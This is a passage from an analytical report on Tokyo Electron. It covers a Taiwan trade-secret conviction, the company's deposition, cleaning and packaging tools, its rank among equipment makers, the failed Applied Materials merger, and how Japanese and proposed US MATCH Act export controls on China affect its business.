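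In August prosecutors charged Chen and two TSMC engineers under the National Security Act and the Trade Secrets Act. In December they charged the Taiwan unit with four counts of failing to supervise Chen and sought a fine of NT$120 million. In January 2026 they added charges against the unit, Chen, another TSMC engineer and a Tokyo Electron employee accused of destroying evidence, and sought a further NT$25 million from the unit, according to Hsieh and Wu of Taiwan's Central News Agency.

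On 27 April 2026, the court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and the three TSMC engineers to six, three and two years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). The Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended ten-month sentence for deleting images. The court also fined the unit NT$150 million ($4.8 million), slightly more than prosecutors had requested. It suspended the fine for three years on condition that the unit pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury within a year. This was the first conviction of a company under the amended National Security Act, according to Bruyas's *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (2026).

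Tokyo Electron had dismissed Chen in 2025. After the verdict, it said neither the court nor its own investigation had found any involvement by the company as an organisation, and it promised tighter control of information. The judge said Chen had mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work, according to WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026). Investigators found TSMC material in the company's cloud storage, but TSMC told the court the secrets had gone no further than the Taiwan unit and its parent. The unit accepted the ruling and did not appeal, Lee (2026) reported in *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*.

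The fine is about 0.15 per cent of Tokyo Electron's annual sales in Taiwan. The position Chen was after would have been worth far more, because the supplier of a machine that becomes the process of record at 2 nm can expect repeat orders as TSMC adds capacity, and years of parts and service sales after that. The case also shows that Tokyo Electron still had to compete for individual etch steps, even though it was already a major TSMC supplier and had received a TSMC award for its performance in 2024.

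### Deposition

Tokyo Electron's deposition business goes back to the Thermco furnaces of the 1960s. A modern batch furnace stands upright and heats a stack of about 100 wafers in a quartz tube. In chemical vapour deposition, the film keeps growing as long as the gases flow, so it can end up thicker at the top of a deep hole than at the bottom.

Atomic layer deposition avoids this by alternating two gases, each of which stops reacting once it has used every available site on the surface. The first gas sticks to the surface as a thin layer. The machine then flushes out the excess and lets in the second gas, which reacts with that layer. Each cycle adds roughly 0.1 nm wherever the gases can reach, including the walls of deep holes, so a 5 nm film takes about 50 cycles.

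Batch furnaces make up for these slow cycles by treating many wafers together. Suppose a film needs 50 cycles, and each cycle takes a minute in a furnace that holds 100 wafers but six seconds in a single-wafer chamber. In 50 minutes, the furnace coats 100 wafers and the chamber coats ten. But single-wafer chambers heat and cool quickly, can more easily use plasma to form films at lower temperatures, and lose one wafer to a fault instead of 100.

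Kokusai Electric has about 70 per cent of the market in batch atomic layer deposition, and Tokyo Electron has most of the rest, according to SemiAnalysis. DIGITIMES's *Kokusai Electric gains from Hitachi split as AI memory demand surges* (2026) describes how Kokusai, which is also Japanese, split from Hitachi, was later bought by the investment firm KKR, and has since benefited from demand for AI memory. Kokusai's largest market is NAND, followed by DRAM.

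Other companies hold most of the market for single-wafer deposition. The Dutch company ASM International is strong in atomic layer deposition, Lam in films for memory, and Applied Materials in physical vapour deposition (PVD), which knocks atoms off a block of metal so that they land on the wafer. In April 2025 Kawai said that Tokyo Electron was starting to enter two segments it had not yet tapped, single-wafer plasma CVD and PVD. Demand should grow for all these firms as chips gain layers, as the head of Tokyo Electron Miyagi said in TrendForce's *Japanese Equipment Giant TEL Emerges as Major Winner as EUV Orders Surge* (2024).

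### Cleaning

Fabs clean wafers many times between other steps, because a particle or a trace of metal can ruin the next layer. Older machines dip a batch of wafers into tanks of chemicals, while newer ones spin each wafer under a set of nozzles. A mixture of ammonia and hydrogen peroxide lifts off particles, dilute hydrofluoric acid strips thin oxide, and hot sulphuric acid with peroxide removes resist. The machine then rinses the wafer with purified water and dries it.

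Drying is the risky part of cleaning fine structures, because surface tension can topple them as it does lines of resist. Water between two walls 10 nm apart pulls them together with a pressure of up to about 140 atmospheres. The gaps on either side of a wall rarely dry at exactly the same rate, so the forces on it usually don't cancel. Under the same pressure, a wall twice as tall bends 16 times as far. Walls that touch may stick together permanently. Rinsing with isopropyl alcohol before drying cuts the pull by about 70 per cent.

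For the most fragile structures, the machine can replace the alcohol with carbon dioxide under pressure. Above 31°C and about 73 atmospheres, carbon dioxide becomes supercritical, which means it has no boundary between liquid and gas and therefore no surface tension. Tokyo Electron sells a cleaning machine with this kind of dryer, and bought an American firm called Supercritical Systems in 2000. In 2012 it paid about $250 million for FSI International, a Minnesota maker of cleaning machines. That purchase added spray cleaning and a method of knocking off particles with jets of frozen gas.

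SCREEN remains the largest maker of wafer-cleaning machines, ahead of Tokyo Electron. Lam, ACM Research and Samsung's equipment subsidiary, SEMES, also compete, so a fab that could not buy from Tokyo Electron would have alternatives for most cleaning steps. Tokyo Electron has fewer rivals in supercritical drying, though SEMES also makes machines for it.

### Probers and bonders

Sales of Tokyo Electron's probers and bonders have grown quickly with HBM. One bad chip ruins a whole stack, so it helps to test chips before assembly. If 1 per cent of chips were faulty and none were screened out, about 8 per cent of 8-chip stacks and 15 per cent of 16-chip stacks would fail. The company's new Prexa SDP prober helps packaging plants select good chips, and Envalith reports that the company expects prober sales alone to exceed ¥100 billion in the year to March 2027. Its main rival in probers is Tokyo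 Seimitsu, also a Japanese firm. DRAM makers thin their wafers to a few hundredths of a millimetre for stacking, and they need bonders to attach these wafers to a rigid support. Sales of bonders and debonders reached about ¥30 billion in the year to March 2025, triple the figure two years earlier, and Tokyo Electron expects bonders, debonders and related laser tools to bring in about ¥500 billion over five years. That forecast depends partly on newer uses, such as joining NAND wafers and, later, putting the power wiring on the back of logic chips, and the company will have to compete for those orders with EV Group of Austria and SUSS MicroTec.

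## Rank among the five largest makers, and a test of the chokepoint claim

Tokyo Electron is the fourth-largest maker of chipmaking equipment. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts the market at $136.2 billion in 2025, up 13 per cent from 2024, with the same five companies at the top in both years. The table lists them by rank, with revenue for calendar 2025 or the closest financial year.

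| Company | Main machines | Revenue | Overlap with Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands) | Scanners | €32.7 billion (about $37 billion), calendar 2025 | None; its scanners work alongside Tokyo Electron's tracks |
| Applied Materials (US) | Deposition, etching, polishing, ion implantation | $28.4 billion, year to October 2025 | Deposition, etching |
| Lam Research (US) | Etching, deposition | About $20.6 billion, calendar 2025 | Etching, deposition, cleaning; its dry resist competes with tracks |
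| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Coater/developers, etching, deposition, cleaning | ¥2.44 trillion ($15.4 billion), year to March 2026 | n/a |
| KLA (US) | Inspection and measurement | About $12.7 billion, calendar 2025 | Almost none |

The makers' financial years and currencies differ. Tokyo Electron's sales come to $15.4 billion at about ¥158 to the dollar, but would be $16.3 billion at ¥150, which is closer to the average rate during that year.

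Exchange rates also help explain why Tokyo Electron fell from third place in 2021 to fourth in 2025, behind Lam. At the 2021 rate of about ¥110 to the dollar, the company's latest sales would be worth about $22 billion, more than Lam's. A stronger yen would have made its machines more expensive abroad and probably lost it some orders, but the fall in rank is still weak evidence of a decline. The two companies have swapped places before, with Tokyo Electron ahead in 2012 and Lam ahead in 2013, 2016 and 2017.

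Tokyo Electron has about 10 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, depending on what counts as equipment revenue. Its total sales equal 11 per cent of TechInsights' market total, and its sales of new machines alone equal a little over 8 per cent. TechInsights seems to leave out most service revenue, since it credits ASML with only $27.5 billion.

Tokyo Electron's profits are growing much faster than the market did in 2025. In October 2026 it forecast an operating profit of ¥1.17 trillion ($7.4 billion) for the year to March 2027, up 87 per cent, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). The company's chief financial officer, Hiroshi Kawamoto, saw no sign that customers' interest was slowing. Investors were more nervous about spending on AI, and the shares fell 5 per cent before the results came out.

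### The failed merger with Applied Materials

Tokyo Electron nearly merged with Applied Materials. In September 2013 the two companies agreed to an all-share deal that valued the combined business at about $29 billion. Applied's shareholders would own 68 per cent of a new Dutch holding company, to be called Eteris, and Tokyo Electron's would own 32 per cent. Gary Dickerson of Applied would be chief executive and Tetsuro Higashi of Tokyo Electron chairman. By then a few giant chipmakers placed most of the orders, and each new generation of machines cost more to develop. The partners expected to save $500 million a year by the third year.

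Shareholders approved the deal in June 2014, but competition authorities in several countries also had to clear it. Applied had about 16 per cent of the world market in 2013 and Tokyo Electron about 9 per cent. Both made etching and deposition machines, so they offered to sell some of the overlapping businesses. The US Justice Department rejected the offer as inadequate, and the companies dropped the merger on 27 April 2015.

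The department's main objection was that the proposed sales would not replace the competition lost through the merger, particularly in developing equipment for the next generation of chips. It considered Applied and Tokyo Electron the two largest competitors with the knowledge and resources to develop machines for volume production outside lithography. The buyer of a product line would get a working machine and its customers, but not necessarily the research budget or the early access to chipmakers' plans needed to design the next machine.

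This is also a reason to be careful with market shares when judging a chokepoint. They cover only the firms that sell a machine now, and fewer or more firms may be able to develop its successor.

### If Tokyo Electron stopped shipping

Advanced fabs need machines for all the main chipmaking steps that Tokyo Electron serves, though dry resist may eventually remove the need for tracks at some layers. Whether a step is a chokepoint therefore depends mainly on how many other firms could replace Tokyo Electron, how quickly, and whether a government can restrict the supply.

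If a supplier with a share *s* of the market stops shipping, its rivals have to multiply their output by 1/(1 − *s*) to meet the same demand. That factor is about 11 for coater/developers, where Tokyo Electron's share is 91 per cent, and about 1.3 for dry etching, where its share is 23 per cent.

If rivals could expand by 50 per cent a year, the makers of etchers would fill the gap in about eight months and the makers of coater/developers in about six years. That growth rate is fast but conceivable, since Tokyo Electron expects its own coater/developer sales to grow by more than that in the current year.

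The calculation has serious limits because it treats all machines in a category as interchangeable and counts sales, which are a poor guide to capability. SCREEN could build more DUV tracks, but a fab that needs EUV tracks could not use them instead. If Tokyo Electron has 100 per cent of EUV tracks in volume production, the formula divides by zero because rivals would have no production to expand.

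The low figure for etching can be misleading too. A DRAM maker that lost Tokyo Electron's machines for the capacitor etch could buy plenty of other etchers, but it would need months of running test wafers to approve one for that step. Lam has the engineers and factories to attempt a replacement, so the delay would probably be much shorter than for EUV tracks.

If shipments halted, installed machines would also keep running for as long as parts and service lasted. The halt would first stop fabs from expanding or moving to new processes. It would affect expansion quickly in an EUV fab, because each new scanner needs a track beside it.

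### Servicing as a second lever

Cutting off service would affect machines already installed, which a halt in shipments would not. Parts, servicing, upgrades and used machines brought in ¥626 billion, about 26 per cent of Tokyo Electron's sales, in the year to March 2026. That is ¥6.5 million ($41,000) for each of the 96,000 machines it had shipped by 2025. Many of those machines are no longer in use, so customers spend more than that, on average, on each one still working.

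The need for service differs by machine. Plasma wears out the parts inside an etching chamber, and a track needs clean nozzles and calibrated hot plates. A fab can do some of this work itself, stockpile parts or buy copies of them. It would have more trouble with software, rare faults and adjustments for a new process.

A partial test came in October 2022, when new American rules led Lam and KLA to withdraw staff from YMTC, a Chinese NAND maker. YMTC kept producing and later released denser chips. But Japanese firms could still service their own machines there, so YMTC never lost all its foreign support.

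American and Japanese rules still differ in this way. US rules bar Lam, KLA and Applied Materials from servicing machines in restricted Chinese fabs, while Japan and the Netherlands let Tokyo Electron and ASML continue, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. ChinaTalk considers this a major gap in the controls.

### China under Japan's controls

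Japan has already used its power to restrict what Tokyo Electron exports. In July 2023 it began to require export licences for 23 more types of chipmaking equipment. The rules do not name China, but China is not among the 42 friendly countries and territories for which licences are easier to get.

The list covers parts of every main Tokyo Electron product line:

- **Coater/developers:** machines designed for EUV. Tracks for DUV are not on the list.
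- **Etching:** three types, including isotropic etchers that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon, which chipmakers need for gate-all-around transistors.
- **Deposition:** eleven types, the largest group.
- **Cleaning:** three types.

The control on EUV tracks costs the company almost nothing in China, because Chinese fabs cannot get EUV scanners to go with them. Withholding DUV tracks would be more effective. Without EUV, a Chinese fab has to print its densest layers in several DUV exposures, and each exposure needs its own coating and developing, usually with extra etching and deposition.

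Tokyo Electron's sales to China grew after the controls began. China's share of revenue rose from roughly a quarter in the year to March 2023 to 44 per cent in the year to March 2024, as Chinese firms bought machines for older types of chip and stocked up in case the rules tightened. The share fell to a little over 40 per cent the next year, although sales to China rose from about ¥800 billion to about ¥1 trillion. In the year to March 2026 it was 34.1 per cent, on sales of ¥833 billion. The share fell partly because other customers were buying more.

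The decline has continued. From January to March 2026, Tokyo Electron made 27 per cent of its sales in China, down from a peak of 50 per cent in the second quarter of 2024. The company dismissed the head of its China business in 2026, well after the decline had started.

Other Japanese suppliers have had similar trouble. Wang (2026), in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*, reported that five Japanese suppliers, including Tokyo Electron, together sold 12 per cent less to China in the year to March 2026. It was the first such fall on record and took their sales to China to ¥1.47 trillion, according to 齐 (2026), in *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%*, which relays reporting by Nikkei Asia. Combined sales to China fell by nearly 20 per cent at the three that make wafer fabrication equipment, Tokyo Electron, SCREEN and Kokusai. They rose at both Advantest, which specialises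 in testing, and Disco, which specialises in cutting and grinding wafers.

China's equipment market was almost flat at $49.3 billion in 2025, so weaker demand there did not cause the fall. Chinese suppliers took a larger share of the market. MIR, a Japanese research firm, estimates that they supplied 21 per cent of China's wafer fabrication equipment by value in 2025, up from 10 per cent in 2021.

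### The MATCH Act

The US Congress is now close to passing a law that would pressure Japan to go further. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' exports.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced on 2 April, could reach a machine built in Kumamoto. It would extend U.S. authority to any foreign machine with any controlled American content, or with chips presumably designed or made using American technology. Practically every modern machine contains such chips. The countrywide restrictions would not apply to existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

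Under its own chokepoint test, the bill covers equipment that China and other "countries of concern" do not produce in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) made this test more exact. It treats a Chinese machine as comparable only if advanced chipmakers outside those countries would be at least as willing to use it in volume production, and Chinese output as sufficient only if it could meet 75 per cent of those countries' demand.

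Most of Tokyo Electron's product lines would probably fall under that definition. MIR puts Chinese suppliers' share of their home market in 2025 at 37 per cent for etching and 30 per cent for cleaning. These are shares of purchases, so they may understate what Chinese factories could produce, but both are far below 75 per cent. The Senate's test is also broader than the usual idea of a chokepoint, because it depends only on whether China can replace a machine. A product with five strong suppliers in Japan, the United States and Europe would still qualify.

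Both original texts of the bill named cryogenic etching equipment, which Lam and Tokyo Electron make. Lawmakers removed the countrywide ban on this equipment in April, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The amended bill still prohibited foreign firms from selling to the Chinese chipmakers CXMT, YMTC and SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* called the change somewhat cosmetic, because existing controls already kept cryogenic etchers from Chinese chipmakers.

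The MATCH Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Two days earlier Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal names Tokyo Electron and ASML as the companies whose sales and servicing the Act would restrict. Negotiators had softened the servicing rules so that companies could service restricted machines in China with American permission, instead of being banned outright.

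If the bill became law at the end of December with the 150-day period unchanged, Japan would have until about the end of May 2027. The original texts allowed one extension of up to 90 days. The Dutch government is trying to get the measure removed from the defence bill, and its trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

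### Slower fabs or faster substitutes

Supporters of tighter controls argue that China depends on foreign machines and will for years. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China could not make its own chips without foreign machines. He overstated the case, since China makes many older chips and Chinese suppliers already sell machines for most steps. The claim is more plausible for advanced chips.

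The House Select Committee on China has made much of the argument for closing gaps between allies' export controls. In October 2025 it reported that the five largest toolmakers had sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024, about 39 per cent of their combined revenue. A second report, in April 2026, described legal and illegal ways in which China was building its chip industry and recommended the MATCH Act, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. If Japan allows sales that the United States blocks, a Chinese fab can buy from Tokyo Electron what it cannot buy from Lam, so Lam loses the order with little effect on the fab.

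The opposing argument is that controls give Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy from local suppliers whose machines they would otherwise reject. Those suppliers then gain revenue and, more importantly, experience in real fabs. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML has sales to protect, but TechInsights also found that Chinese vendors had gained as foreign suppliers pulled back under the restrictions.

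The Chinese market figures support this only in part. Japan restricts some etching and cleaning machines, but between 2021 and 2025 Chinese suppliers' share rose by 27 percentage points in etching and by only 7 in cleaning, from 23 to 30 per cent. Controls probably speed up substitution most where Chinese firms already have good products, as AMEC and Naura do in etching. Imported tracks are harder for them to replace, since ACM shipped its first KrF track only in September 2025. China was also subsidising its toolmakers long before 2022 and would have continued without the controls.

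The MATCH Act's cost to Tokyo Electron would depend on how much of its Chinese business comes from restricted fabs, which the company does not disclose. As a rough comparison, JPMorgan expects the bill to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). That is about half of what ASML now earns in China. Losing half its Chinese sales would have cost Tokyo Electron about ¥420 billion, or 17 per cent of revenue, in the year to March 2026. The real loss would probably be smaller, because DUV scanners are a main target of the bill and Tokyo Electron does not make them.

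Lam's experience also suggests that a toolmaker can keep much of its Chinese business under strict rules. China supplied 35 per cent of Lam's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, or $2.89 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). Lam said the licence rules had reduced its sales there and might reduce them further. Tokyo Electron can at least withstand some losses in China while AI demand lasts, since it forecast its 87 per cent rise in profit after China's share of its sales had fallen to 27 per cent.
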